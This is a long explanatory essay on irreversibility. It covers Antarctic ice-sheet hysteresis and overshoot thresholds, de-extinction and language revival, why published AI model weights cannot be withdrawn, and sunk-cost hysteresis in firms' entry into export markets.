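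Even at this pace, the temperature changed faster than the ice could adjust. The researchers therefore also held the temperature steady at every full degree, and at some half degrees, until the volume of ice stopped changing. These equilibrium runs give better estimates of the thresholds.

As the model warmed, the ice sheet at first grew slightly because of the extra snow. Between 1 and 2.5 °C, the grounding lines in West Antarctica began a strong retreat, which eventually added more than 2 metres to sea level. Garbe and his colleagues put the threshold for this retreat at around 2 °C. Between 6 and 9 °C, the height feedback began in East Antarctica, and the total ice loss passed 70%, enough to raise sea level by more than 40 metres. Above 10 °C, the continent became virtually ice-free.

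In the equilibrium runs, the ice sheet had regained nearly all its volume by the time the climate had cooled to its pre-industrial temperature, but the ice was not all in the same places as before the warming. The West Antarctic grounding lines did not return to their present positions until the climate was at least 1 °C colder than pre-industrial. The tipping threshold and the return threshold for West Antarctica are therefore at least 3 °C apart.

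Recovery requires more cooling in the slow cooling run, where the original volume returns at about −3 °C and most grounding lines return at about −4 °C. Part of that difference is due to slow recovery rather than hysteresis. At 6 °C of warming, the gap between the warming and cooling paths was more than 35 metres of sea level in the slow runs but only a little over 20 metres in equilibrium.

Garbe and colleagues suggest that the present ice sheet may be left over from the last ice age, when the planet was 3 to 4 °C colder. In their model, if Antarctica started out bare, today's West Antarctic ice would not form in today's climate.

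### Newer models and a wider gap

A February 2026 preprint by Swierczek-Jereczek, Alvarez-Solas and colleagues, *Highlighting processes underlying the stability and hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, repeats the exercise with a different ice-sheet model and a different warming method. When warming is steady, the temperature keeps rising while a region collapses, so the collapse appears spread over a range of temperatures. The new method raises the temperature only while the ice sheet is losing less than 40 billion tonnes a year, about a quarter of the loss rate measured between 2008 and 2018. When the loss is faster, the method holds the temperature constant until the ice settles.

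This showed 12 separate collapses during warming and about 15 sudden advances during cooling. The thresholds for three regions were:

| Region | Collapses at | Regrows at |
|---|---|---|
| West Antarctica | just under 2.3 °C | below 0 °C |
| Wilkes basin (East Antarctica) | 5.9 °C | below 1 °C |
| Aurora basin (East Antarctica) | 8.6 °C | 2.6 °C |

For the ice sheet as a whole, the widest temperature gap between losing a given volume of ice and regaining it was about 4.5 °C, compared with 2.5 °C in Garbe's equilibrium runs. The preprint attributes the difference mainly to seawater that tides push a short way under the grounded ice, where it causes melting. The older model left this process out. The newer model also lets fast-flowing ice slide more easily.

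Garbe's team had started the cooling only from bare rock, which left open whether an ice sheet that had lost only West Antarctica would need as much cooling to regrow. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues started from several partly melted states and found that losing less ice usually did not make the lost part easier to regain. In most cases, the ice volume hardly changed as the temperature fell until it reached the path of regrowth from bare rock, which it then followed.

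Cooling may at first cause further ice loss. When the model cooled from 2.3 °C of warming to the pre-industrial temperature, the ice sheet lost enough ice to raise sea level by about another metre. Colder air brought less snow, while the sea was still too warm for the ice to advance.

They call the loss of West Antarctica's ice, which would raise the sea by 3.5 to 4.5 metres, irreversible "in practical terms", because cooling below the pre-industrial level is unlikely and would probably cause harm of its own. The ice returns in the model, and the planet has often been colder than in 1850, so the loss is not strictly irreversible. But to regrow the ice, people would have to reverse all the warming so far, cool the planet by at least another degree, and keep it there for longer than any government has lasted.

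Other recent studies also find hysteresis but put some of the tipping thresholds lower. Leloup, Quiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet With a Coupled Climate‐Ice‐Sheet Model*, held carbon dioxide at fixed levels and started each simulation with either the pre-industrial ice sheet or none. The same carbon dioxide level led to very different amounts of ice, depending on whether the simulation started with an ice sheet. Chandler, Langebroek and colleagues (2025), in *Antarctic Ice Sheet tipping in the last 800,000 years*, simulated the ice ages and the warm periods between them. In those simulations, West Antarctica switched between an intact and a collapsed state. According to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's summary, *Present-Day Warming Nearing Critical Threshold for West Antarctic Ice Sheet Stability* (2025), the study found that little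 or no further ocean warming might be enough to cause the next collapse.

Winkelmann, Garbe and others divided the ice sheet into 18 basins and looked for a threshold in each. Some basins lost ice gradually as the modelled climate warmed, while others tipped. The announcement from the research institute PIK, *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026), reports that about 40% of West Antarctica's ice is in areas that today's warming may already have committed to long-term loss. It gives a threshold range of 2 to 5 °C for the Wilkes basin, below the 5.9 °C in the table. A single threshold of 2 °C now looks too simple for West Antarctica and too high for some of its basins.

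### Overshooting a threshold and turning back

If some of these thresholds are so close, the world may well cross them, but crossing them does not by itself determine what happens to the ice. In the landscape picture, the ball starts to roll when the left valley disappears, but it moves slowly at first because the ground is almost flat. If the valley returns before the ball has passed the place where the hilltop re-forms, the ball rolls back.

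Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, worked out how long such an overshoot can last. For a temperature that rises above the threshold and falls back in a symmetrical curve, the system does not tip if

χ < 16τ²/tₑ²

Here tₑ is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system needs to recover from a small disturbance at the temperature where warming finally settles. The size of the overshoot, χ, is a ratio:

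χ = (peak − threshold)/(threshold − final temperature)

Rearranging gives the longest safe stay above the threshold:

tₑ < 4τ/√χ

Suppose the threshold is 2 °C, warming peaks at 2.5 °C, and the temperature then settles at 1.5 °C. The overshoot and the final margin are both 0.5 °C, so χ = 1 and the limit is 4τ. If τ were 100 years, a figure chosen only for illustration, the temperature could stay above 2 °C for up to 400 years. If warming peaked at 4 °C instead, the overshoot would be four times as large, so χ would be 4 and the limit would halve to 200 years.

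A short, high overshoot can therefore be safer than a long, low one. One example comes from a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, with a threshold set at 4 °C. The circulation collapsed when warming peaked at 5 °C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C. It did not collapse when warming peaked at 6 °C but settled within 1,150 years.

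One model of an ice cap had a threshold of 2 °C of warming. The ice survived a peak of 3 °C if warming was back at 1.5 °C within 400 years, but it disappeared after a peak of 3.5 °C and a return that took 350 years. It also survived a peak of 5 °C with a return in 120 years, though the researchers doubt that available technology could cool the planet that quickly. In another of their models, the same scenario killed the Amazon forest, because forests respond much faster than ice.

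The model behind these figures represents the ice cap with a single equation for the latitude of the ice's edge, in which the feedback comes from sunlight that the ice reflects. It has no grounding line or surface height, so the figures are not deadlines for Antarctica. Ritchie and his co-authors also took the 2 °C threshold from earlier work, and they say more complex models still need to show the same behaviour.

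ICCI's *Intense Ocean Warming, Even If Temporary, Could Trigger Major Antarctic Ice Loss* (2026) describes less encouraging results from a study with a fuller model. In its simulations, the sea around Antarctica became extremely warm for a time. After the researchers removed the warming, the water could cool within a few decades, but 14 major ice streams kept retreating for centuries. This suggests that cooling the water may not stop the retreat for many generations, though it does not yet prove that the loss is permanent.

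The formula also applies only if the final temperature is below the threshold. If the most sensitive West Antarctic basins tip at 1.3 °C or less, as the 18-basin study suggests they might, then a world that settles at 1.5 °C stays above their threshold, and they will tip however short the overshoot is.

### Crossing a threshold is not yet commitment

Scientists use "committed" in two ways here. In the slow-warming experiments, ice is committed to loss at a given temperature if it would eventually disappear with the temperature held at that level. The 40% figure for West Antarctica has this meaning. In the overshoot analysis, a system is committed once it has changed so much that bringing the temperature back down no longer saves it. Ice that is committed in the first sense can still be saved if the temperature comes back down soon enough.

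In a slow system, centuries may pass between crossing the threshold and the point after which the change is much harder to undo. Reversing the change takes far less cooling during that time than afterwards. In the simple example, an ice sheet with a threshold of 2 °C needs a return to 1.5 °C if people act in time. If they act too late, and the ice sheet behaves like the West Antarctic ice sheet in Garbe's model, it needs −1 °C or colder. The faster people can cool the planet, the longer they can wait before they start.

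There may be little warning before parts of the Antarctic ice sheet collapse. In the simulations by Swierczek-Jereczek and his colleagues, West Antarctica and the Wilkes basin added almost nothing to sea level before they collapsed. In Garbe's slow run, too, large parts of West Antarctica still looked intact at temperatures where they disappeared in the equilibrium runs.

Peter Cox, one of Ritchie's co-authors, told Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that because of overshoot "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Steven Lade, who was not involved in the study, worried in the same article that people would read it as permission to wait a century. The formula partly supports both views, since it shows that crossing a threshold is no reason to give up, but the time it allows depends on τ and on the threshold.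 Nobody knows either value for Antarctica well enough to plan a delay around it.

### How far to trust the thresholds

All these thresholds come from models. Chandler and colleagues point out that measurements of Antarctica's ice gains and losses cover only about 40 years, which is far too short to show where an ice sheet would settle. In Garbe's model, the exact West Antarctic threshold was highly sensitive to the settings and grid size. The 2026 preprint describes its 16-kilometre grid as too coarse for reliable figures on grounding-line collapse. Its simulations also left out the extra warming when dark rock and water replace bright ice.

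The agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Garbe's experiment, the ice-age simulations and the 18-basin study all used the Parallel Ice Sheet Model and share several authors. The 2026 preprint and the work by Leloup and colleagues are more independent, and both found strong hysteresis. The existence of a gap is therefore fairly well supported, but its width is much less certain.

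The geological record shows that Antarctic ice grew from almost nothing about 34 million years ago, when the planet cooled by 4 to 5 °C. But that cooling was natural and happened over a very long time, and no one has seen human-caused cooling bring back a lost ice sheet.

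## Extinct species, undocumented languages and published model weights

In the Antarctic models, cooling alone brings the ice back, because new snow builds an ice sheet without any record of the old one. But an extinct species could return only if someone rebuilt it, which would require knowing what it was.

A loss can be considered strictly irreversible when the information needed to rebuild the earlier state no longer exists anywhere. If two different animals would have left exactly the same traces, nobody could tell from those traces which of them had lived, however good the laboratory. If a hundred positions in a genome are unknown and each could hold either of two letters, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible genomes. A biologist might build the right one by luck but would have no way to know it was right. If the information survives, in frozen cells or old books, the loss may still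 be irreversible in practice.

The criterion is only a proposal, and extinct animals, silent languages and published AI models each cause it some trouble.

### An ibex that lived for seven minutes

The Pyrenean ibex, or bucardo, was a wild mountain goat. Biologists took skin cells from the last one before it died and stored them. *Production of Cloned Bighorn Sheep Embryos Using ISCNT via HMC* describes how Folch and others later fused these cells with eggs from domestic goats and placed the embryos in female Spanish ibex or ibex-goat hybrids. A kid was born in 2003 and died seven minutes later of a lung deformity.

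The cloning produced one short-lived kid with the bucardo's nuclear DNA. Even a healthy kid couldn't have restored a population, because all the cells came from one individual.

Some conservationists would not count even the cloned kid as a bucardo. They call it a proxy because clones differ from their originals in epigenetics, the chemical marks that affect which genes are active. *De-Extinction* replies that human activity alters these marks in wild species too, so by that standard every species saved by captive breeding would be extinct and replaced by a proxy. The reply is convincing, since hardly anyone considers captive-bred animals proxies.

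Stored cells can still be useful, despite the death of the bucardo kid. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* reports two clones of a stallion whose cells were frozen in 1980. The roughly 3,000 living Przewalski's horses all descend from 12 animals, and the clones could bring back genes that the herd had nearly lost. This was easier than reviving the bucardo because the clones had a living species to join.

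### The "dire wolf" of 2025

Nobody has frozen cells from a dire wolf, a predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company, nevertheless announced that it had brought the species back, writing on its website that "The dire wolf is no longer extinct" (Hiltzik, 2025, *This genetics firm didn't resurrect the extinct dire wolf*).

The company's scientists had read DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull. They then edited 20 sites on 14 genes in grey wolf cells to produce larger animals with pale coats, according to Scientific American. They moved the edited nuclei into dog eggs and the resulting embryos into dogs. *Engineered proxies and the illusion of de-extinction* reports two live births from 45 embryos. Five of the edits did not come from the dire wolf genome, The Wildlife Society reports. The scientists used one of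 these five to produce the white coat because a dire wolf gene for pale fur can make grey wolves blind and deaf.

Twenty edits is a very small number compared with the differences between the two species. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, estimates that they share 99.5% of their DNA. In a genome of a billion letters, which is smaller than that of many vertebrates, the other 0.5% would be 5 million differences. Twenty edits would cover at most one in 250,000 of them. Paul Knoepfler, a cell biologist whom Hiltzik quotes, also puts the differences in the millions or tens of millions.

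In *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) specialist group on wild dogs and their relatives praised the cell technique as a significant breakthrough. But it refused to call the animals dire wolves or even proxies for them, and said there was no evidence that their observable traits set them apart from grey wolves.

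Colossal disputes what to call the animals more than it disputes their biology. According to Live Science, Shapiro later said "They're grey wolves with 20 edits" and insisted that the company had said so from the beginning. In its reply to the IUCN, Colossal called them "our proxy dire wolves".

On 1 December 2026 the company announced two more pups, bringing the total to five. All five come from the cells of two male grey wolves, according to UNIAN's *Scientists have created two genetically modified wolves* (2026), and one of them is infertile. Colossal's head of animal management considers 50 genetically diverse founders ideal for a population. So far the project has produced a few dire wolf traits in five captive animals. The rest of their genome is still a grey wolf's, and they have none of the variety that once existed among dire wolves.

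Colossal's mammoth would be a similar hybrid. NPR's *Colossal Biosciences breeds controversy while trying to revive mammoths* (2026) describes a plan to edit Asian elephant cells and have elephants carry the embryos for 22 months.

A species that left no genetic material is even harder to bring back, because there is nothing to clone and no sequence to guide gene editing. Breeders might produce an animal that resembled the fossils, but nobody could check how much of the old genome it had. Philip Seddon, who chaired an IUCN working group on de-extinction, told the Science Media Centre that "for now extinction really is forever". Under the criterion, the extinction of a species without surviving DNA would count as permanent, without the qualifier "for now".

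### Languages with and without records

Wampanoag, or Wôpanâak, is an Algonquian language of south-eastern Massachusetts. The last known reference to anyone speaking it dates from 1833, according to MIT Technology Review (2008). In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, co-founded a project to revive it. The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) explains that she studied linguistics and built a grammar from related Algonquian languages and from documents of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. These documents included land deeds and a Bible that the Puritan minister John Eliot had printed in the 1660s.

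Job Nesutan, Eliot's Wampanoag teacher and servant, helped him translate that Bible but got little credit, according to Constantine (2026) in *Language Reclamation*. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by 2020 the Wampanoag language had more than 100 speakers of varying fluency and an immersion school for children.

The revival of Wampanoag is usually compared with that of Hebrew. The Solutions Journal contrasts the thousands of ancient texts and the state backing behind Hebrew with Baird's one Bible and "handful of legal documents". This understates the Wampanoag record, because the Vineyard Gazette also lists catechisms and wills, and Wampanoag people wrote some of the documents themselves. Those documents matter because a Bible translated under a missionary's direction is doubtful evidence of how people talked at home. Hebrew was also easier to revive because Jews had continued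 to pray, study and write in it, and had mainly lost its everyday spoken use.

Written records still leave gaps, because a language, like a professional skill, consists partly of habits that nobody writes down. Deeds and scripture preserve Wampanoag grammar and a good deal of vocabulary, but no recording of the language exists from before 1833, and documents such as wills rarely include jokes or baby talk.

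If Eliot had never come and the language had lost its last speakers without being written down, linguists could still have worked out from its relatives roughly how its verbs behaved and what many of its words might have looked like. They could not have known which forms its speakers actually used. The Vineyard Gazette gives the example of *nummunnukkoowamonittimunnonup*, a single word meaning "we did strongly love one another". Without texts, a linguist might have constructed something similar but could not have checked it. Linguists face the same limit with languages that died unrecorded, and they can recover even less of those without known relatives. These may have left at most some place names and a few words borrowed by their neighbours.

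The revived Wampanoag is probably best described as the same language as far as the records go, with informed guesses where they stop. Change alone does not make it a different language, since English has changed a great deal since 1663 and is still English. But English speakers learned from older speakers all along, whereas Wampanoag survived mainly on paper for about 160 years. An article from Revitalization objects to calling it "resurrected" at all, because a language is alive only while a community speaks it, and restoring that is continuing work. The objection is fair, and it exposes a limit of the criterion, since the documents existed throughout those years while nobody spoke the language. They made its return possible, but people still had to learn it and teach their children.

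### Weights that Microsoft withdrew

The problem with published AI models is that too much information survives. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic saw no workable way to exclude only them, so it disabled the model for everyone, and requests to the model were failing by 9:59 p.m., according to aicentral's *Grounded*.

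A company that has published a model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four voices. On 5 September, Microsoft said in a notice on the project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code.

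The notice does not mention the weights, but Microsoft also took down those of the larger version, according to AEmotion Studio's page *VibeVoice*. The page still offers them. A user had uploaded a copy at about the time of the withdrawal, and AEmotion Studio and the owner of another *VibeVoice* page both took their copies from there. Another user converted the weights to run on smaller machines, and that version, *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, had 1,890 downloads in one month. AEmotion Studio maintains that all this is legal because Microsoft released the model under a licence that permits copying and remains in force.

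Much the same happened in 2026 with Mage-Flow, an image generator that Microsoft released on 22 July. The weights later disappeared from Microsoft's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* is an unaltered copy downloaded around 30 July. M-vdBerg gives no reason for the removal and offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks, but that would still leave the repackaged files in Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*.

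*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the sharing of weights "irreversible", and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls a downloaded model "impossible to retract". Strictly, these descriptions are too strong, because every copy is on a device whose owner could delete it. But there is no list of these devices and no way to make their owners comply. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy and the authorities have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the others. On average 10 copies would survive, and the chance of deleting them all would be about 1 in 23,000. Any remaining copy could then be duplicated to replace the others.

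Publishing weights is therefore irreversible in practice. Even one copy on a forgotten hard disk prevents a full withdrawal, whereas a surviving tube of frozen cells or a Bible in a lost language may keep it possible to revive the species or language. Partial withdrawal still helps, since the same International AI Safety Report notes that removing a model from the big platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

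### Partial records and close copies

The dire wolf shows that the criterion usually has to be applied to each part of a loss separately. Some of the animal's DNA survives, and recovering it is a practical problem, but anything that left no trace can't be recovered. Similarly, the Wampanoag texts preserve the language's grammar but not its intonation.

It is also hard to know that information is gone. The fossils that Colossal used gave more complete data than those in a 2021 study of the same species. Before that, someone might have concluded that parts of the genome were lost when they were preserved in a tooth. Calling a loss strictly irreversible therefore means that nobody has found a record or expects to, and a new fossil or a box of old letters can overturn that judgment.

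The criterion also does not specify how close a copy must be to the original. Shapiro told The Independent that the edited wolves "recreate functional dire wolves in the ecosystems of today". If function is the standard, as in Verbruggen's definition of reversibility, any animal that hunted and lived as dire wolves did would be enough, and a complete record is unnecessary. Colossal has not shown that its animals meet even this standard. They live in a guarded reserve, and the company has no plans yet to release them. They fall far short if the goal is to bring back the species itself.

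In a *Biology Letters* paper summarised by the Russian news site iXBT, Andrew Davinack and Charlotte Daniels argue that extinction ends a line of descent and is more than a loss of genetic information. They say even a flawless copy of the genome would not bring a species back, though they think cloning from preserved cells has a sounder basis because it keeps a direct biological link. They add that a perfectly recreated dire wolf would live among different prey and in a different climate.

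Two embryos could have identical DNA even if one was grown from a frozen cell and the other from DNA that a machine assembled from a sequence on a computer. By the information criterion, both restore the same thing, but for Davinack and Daniels only the first continues the line of descent. Examining the adult animals might not reveal which was which. The disagreement is therefore about what people want back, and more data cannot settle it. Someone who cares about descent should regard most extinctions as strictly irreversible, however good the records are.

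The criterion is better at identifying what can't be restored than what can. Nobody can reliably restore the old state if the information is gone and nothing in nature will regrow that state. But even when the information survives, restoration requires something that can use it. Cloning the bucardo from its cells required goat eggs and a living ibex or hybrid to carry the embryo, and Baird needed the related languages to make sense of the texts. If those relatives had also vanished, the same cells and papers would have been much less useful.

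Freezing cells or recording a language's last speakers can keep a later loss from being strictly irreversible. Some conservationists worry that people will then take the loss less seriously. An article from the University of Oxford mocks the idea of a stored genome as a "save game point" and denies that Colossal's animals are extinct species brought back. Ecologists writing for the University of Sydney (2025) point out that living grey wolves are still heavily persecuted. In March 2025, a month before Colossal's announcement, Spain voted to end legal protection for wolves north of the Duero River.

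## Firms that enter a market and stay when conditions reverse

A firm that has entered a foreign market may stay there after conditions reverse because entering involved a sunk cost, which is money it cannot get back. Typical examples are spending on advertising, a dealer network and the redesign of a product for foreign buyers, because a firm that leaves can sell hardly any of these. This is simpler than the case of a murky lake, which its own algae and sediment keep murky, because nothing in the market has to reinforce the firm's presence. Nor does any rule stop the firm from leaving, as a constitution may stop a simple majority from repealing a law.

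### Entry and exit when the price is certain

Avinash Dixit set out the standard model in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). A firm can make one unit of a product a year. It pays a sunk cost k to enter the market and a running cost w for each year it operates. The control is the price P, which the firm cannot influence.

Suppose first that the firm expects today's price to last for ever. At an interest rate ρ, it enters if

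P > w + ρk

because the price has to cover both the running cost and the interest on the money sunk. Once the firm is in, k is gone whether it stays or leaves, so it stays as long as P is above w. In Dixit's main example w is 1, k is 4 and the interest rate is 2.5% a year. The interest on k is then 0.10, so the firm enters above 1.10 and leaves below 1.00. At a price of 1.05 it may be in or out, depending on what the price was before.

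### Why uncertainty pushes the two prices apart

If the price will stay at 1.20, a firm with these costs gains 4.2 from entering, net of the entry cost k, so it enters at once. If the price will instead move in a year to either 1.40 or 1.00, with equal odds, and then stay there, the average is still 1.20 and entering today is still worth 4.2. But the firm can also wait a year and enter only if the price has risen. It then gives up this year's profit of 0.20, but half the time it avoids paying 4 to enter a market where it would earn nothing. Waiting is worth about 6.05, so the firm stays out, although it would enter at 1.20 if the price were certain to stay there.

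For the same reason, a firm can be better off staying in a market where it is losing money. Suppose the price is 0.90 and is equally likely to move to 1.10 or 0.70 in a year. Staying costs the firm 0.10 this year but gives it an even chance of earning 0.10 every year afterwards without paying k again, so staying is worth 1.9. Leaving now is worth only 0.05, because the firm would have to pay the full entry cost to come back. The firm in these examples hesitates because either move would be expensive to reverse, not because it is afraid of risk, since it cares only about its average profit.

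In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) compares such choices to financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something later. A firm outside the market holds an option to enter and uses it up by entering, so being able to wait has option value.

In the full model the price moves all the time. Its percentage changes are random, with no trend in the average and a typical yearly size of σ. A firm outside the market is then worth V₀ and a firm inside it V₁:

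V₀(P) = B × P^β

V₁(P) = (P − w)/ρ + A × P^(−α)

The term (P − w)/ρ is the average value of producing forever, starting from today's price P. The other term in V₁ is the value of the option to leave, which rises as the price falls. V₀ is the value of the option to enter, which rises with the price. The exponents β and −α are the two values of ξ that solve ½σ²ξ(ξ − 1) = ρ.

The firm enters at the price where V₁ exceeds V₀ by k, and leaves at the price where V₁ and V₀ are equal. The two curves must also have the same slope at both prices, since otherwise the firm would do better by acting a little earlier or later. These conditions give four equations for four unknowns, namely A, B and the two prices.

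With σ at 10%, Dixit's firm enters at 1.47 and leaves at 0.77. The entry price is a third above the full cost of 1.10, and the exit price is 23% below the running cost. A firm that came in at 1.47 will therefore stay until the price has almost halved. Solving the same equations for other values gives:

| Entry cost k | Price uncertainty σ | Firm enters above | Firm leaves below |
|---|---|---|---|
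| 4 | none | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | none | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 1.17 | 0.87 |

If future prices are certain, cutting the entry cost to a tenth cuts the gap between the entry and exit prices to a tenth. If price volatility (σ) is 10%, the same cut leaves about two-fifths of the gap, so even a small sunk cost can create a sizeable gap. If entry and exit cost nothing, there is no gap, however much the price moves.

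These two prices are a tipping threshold and a return threshold, just as the lake's two levels of phosphorus inflow are. But Abrams and colleagues would not call the firm's entry a tipping point, because they require self-reinforcing feedback.

Dixit's result on exit does not hold for every kind of investment. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled research projects with unpredictable outcomes. Firms were slow to start these projects, as in Dixit's model, but could be quick to abandon them, sometimes while they still expected a profit.

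### The strong dollar of the 1980s

The dollar rose steeply between 1980 and 1985, so each dollar of a foreign firm's sales in the United States was worth more in its home currency. The exchange rate corresponded to the price in Dixit's model. American firms lost customers to imports. Economists generally expected these losses to reverse, after some delay, once the dollar fell. Many businessmen doubted this because foreign firms had by then paid for their distribution networks and reputations.

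Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, showed that the businessmen's view made economic sense. In their model, which appeared in its final form in 1989, a foreign firm pays N to enter the American market and a smaller amount M each period to stay there. Its operating profit Y rises with the value of the dollar, E. Let V₁ and V₀ now stand for the firm's expected future earnings if it ends this period inside or outside the market, and let δ be the discount it applies to them. The firm is indifferent about entering at the exchange rate E₁ and about leaving at E₀:

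Y(E₁) − N + δV₁ = δV₀

Y(E₀) − M + δV₁ = δV₀

Subtracting one line from the other leaves

Y(E₁) − Y(E₀) = N − M

Since N is larger than M, it takes a stronger dollar to bring the firm in than to keep it there.

The effect is hysteresis rather than slow recovery because it is permanent. In the model, if the dollar rose far enough to attract a foreign firm and then returned to its old level for good, imports would still remain higher.

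Baldwin and Krugman found that the effect need not disappear in a whole economy, even though industries enter and exit at different exchange rates. If industries differ mainly in how competitive their foreign firms are, there is always a range of exchange rates within which no firm enters or exits. Small swings of the dollar then have no lasting effect on imports, while a large swing changes their level until another large one occurs.

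The country must still pay for its imports in the long run, so the exchange rate has to adjust. After a large inflow of foreign capital has pushed the dollar up and drawn foreign firms in, the dollar settles below its old average. This is low enough to balance trade again, but not low enough for domestic firms to win back the markets they lost. The foreign firms stay even though this feedback, unlike the one in the lake's sediment, works against the original disturbance.

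Baldwin and Krugman built the model to clarify their thinking and did not claim to know how large the effect was. They also pointed out that it would be hard to measure, because if a shock big enough to matter comes once in a generation, decades of data may show a stable link between the dollar and trade that breaks when the next shock arrives.

The American record is consistent with their account but does not prove it. The trade deficit grew while the dollar was rising, but did not shrink when the dollar began to fall in 1985. Krugman and Baldwin (1987) considered two possible explanations, long delays in prices and trade volumes and a lasting fall in the exchange rate the country needed. Baldwin's *Some Empirical Evidence on Hysteresis in Aggregate US Import Prices* found strong evidence that the link between the dollar and import prices shifted in the 1980s as hysteresis would predict.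 It also tested two specific explanations, one of them based on the cost of entry, but neither accounted for all the evidence.

### What exporting firms do

Data on individual firms allow a closer test. Sunk costs imply that a firm that exported last year should be more likely to export this year than an otherwise identical firm that did not. But it is difficult to find firms that are otherwise identical, and a well-run factory may export every year simply because exporting is always profitable for it.

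Roberts and Tybout (1997), in *The Decision to Export in Colombia*, tried to separate the two explanations with a statistical model of Colombian factories. Sunk costs were significant, and having exported before raised the probability of exporting by as much as 60 percentage points. An earlier version, *An empirical model of sunk costs and the decision to export*, used data from 1981 to 1989 and found that a factory could return to exporting after one year away much more cheaply than a newcomer could enter. After a longer absence, it had no significant advantage. So some of what a firm gains by paying to enter, such as knowledge of foreign customers, seems to last only while the firm keeps exporting.

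Campa (2000), in *Exchange Rates and Trade*, ran a later test on a sample that began with 2,188 Spanish manufacturers and covered 1990 to 1997. The peseta lost about 20% against other major European currencies between September 1992 and May 1993, which gave many firms a new reason to export. Yet from one year to the next, 94% to 97% of exporters kept exporting and 88% to 92% of non-exporters stayed out. Even after Campa allowed for differences between firms, past exporting strongly affected whether a firm exported, which again pointed to sunk costs.

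Two of Campa's other results are less favourable to the theory. In Dixit's model, firms should be more reluctant to enter or leave a market when the exchange rate is more uncertain, but Campa found no sign of this. If anything, firms were less persistent in the most volatile years, though those years also brought a recession. Entry by new exporters also had little effect on total exports. A 10% fall in the peseta raised exports by about 7.7%, of which new exporters contributed only about 1.5 percentage points.

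That small figure may understate the importance of sunk costs. Campa counted a firm as an exporter if it sold anywhere abroad, so a company that already sold to France and then built a dealer network in the United States did not count as entering a market. He also measured uncertainty with a statistical forecast from past exchange rates, which may not match what managers feared at the time. And Spain was already closely tied to its trading partners. Campa notes that an earlier study by Roberts, Sullivan and Tybout found that new exporters contributed a great deal to export booms in Colombia, Mexico and Morocco, though those countries were also reforming trade at the time.

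Studies of whole economies also reach different results. *Hysteresis in Exports* found strong evidence of hysteresis in manufacturing exports from Japan, but not from Germany or the United States. Campbell (2020), in *Relative Prices and Hysteresis*, compared 360 American manufacturing sectors through two periods of a strong dollar, in the mid-1980s and around 2000. Sectors more open to trade lost employment and output, and the losses lasted surprisingly long after the dollar fell. Competition from China alone could explain the second episode, so Campbell also checked Canada. Canadian manufacturing employment rose from 1998 to 2003, while the Canadian dollar was weak, and fell when the currency strengthened later in the decade.

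Campbell could not tell whether the American losses were permanent or just very slow to reverse, and sees little practical difference between the two. That is right for a 55-year-old who has lost a factory job, but the difference matters more to a government. It can wait if the jobs are returning slowly, but otherwise it would have to push the currency below its old level to get them back. Campbell also offers a simpler reason why a falling dollar often fails to revive employment. If American labour costs drop from 50% above those of competitors to 30% above, firms still have a reason to move production abroad. Relative costs have not yet returned to their old level, so the missing recovery is not evidence of hysteresis.

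The studies support the sunk-cost explanation much better than they support Dixit's claim about uncertainty. Firms seem to pay to enter foreign markets and to stay partly because of that expense. It is less clear that an unpredictable exchange rate makes them stay longer, or that their staying changes a country's total trade much.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Economists had applied the idea of option value to the environment fifteen years before Dixit applied it to entry and exit. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that if an activity could do irreversible damage of uncertain size, an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

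Suppose that logging a forest is worth 12 now and 11 next year. The standing forest is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, and a survey will show which within a year. On average the forest is worth 10, so an owner who has to decide today should log it. An owner who can wait will keep the forest if it is worth 20 and log it for 11 if it is worth nothing, which yields 15.5 on average. Without the survey, an owner who waited would log the forest for 11 instead of 12.

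Dixit's firm can pay to reverse either entry or exit, so it has reason to hesitate over both. The forest's owner can still log after deciding to wait but cannot undo logging, and so has reason to hesitate only over logging.

This argument for delay assumes that the choice will still be available later, which is often false. In the example of the firm facing a price of 1.20, waiting was worth 6.05 and entering at once 4.2. If a rival might take the whole market during the year unless the firm has entered, the firm should enter immediately once the chance of that exceeds about 31%, even though it knows no more about the future price than before. A Colombian exporter that withdraws to wait for a better exchange rate faces a similar risk, since within a couple of years it may have to pay the full cost of entry again. A government that delays cutting emissions until glaciologists can measure Antarctica's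 thresholds more precisely may miss the centuries in which a modest cooling would still have saved the ice.

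## Poland and Hungary: laws that are harder to repeal than to pass

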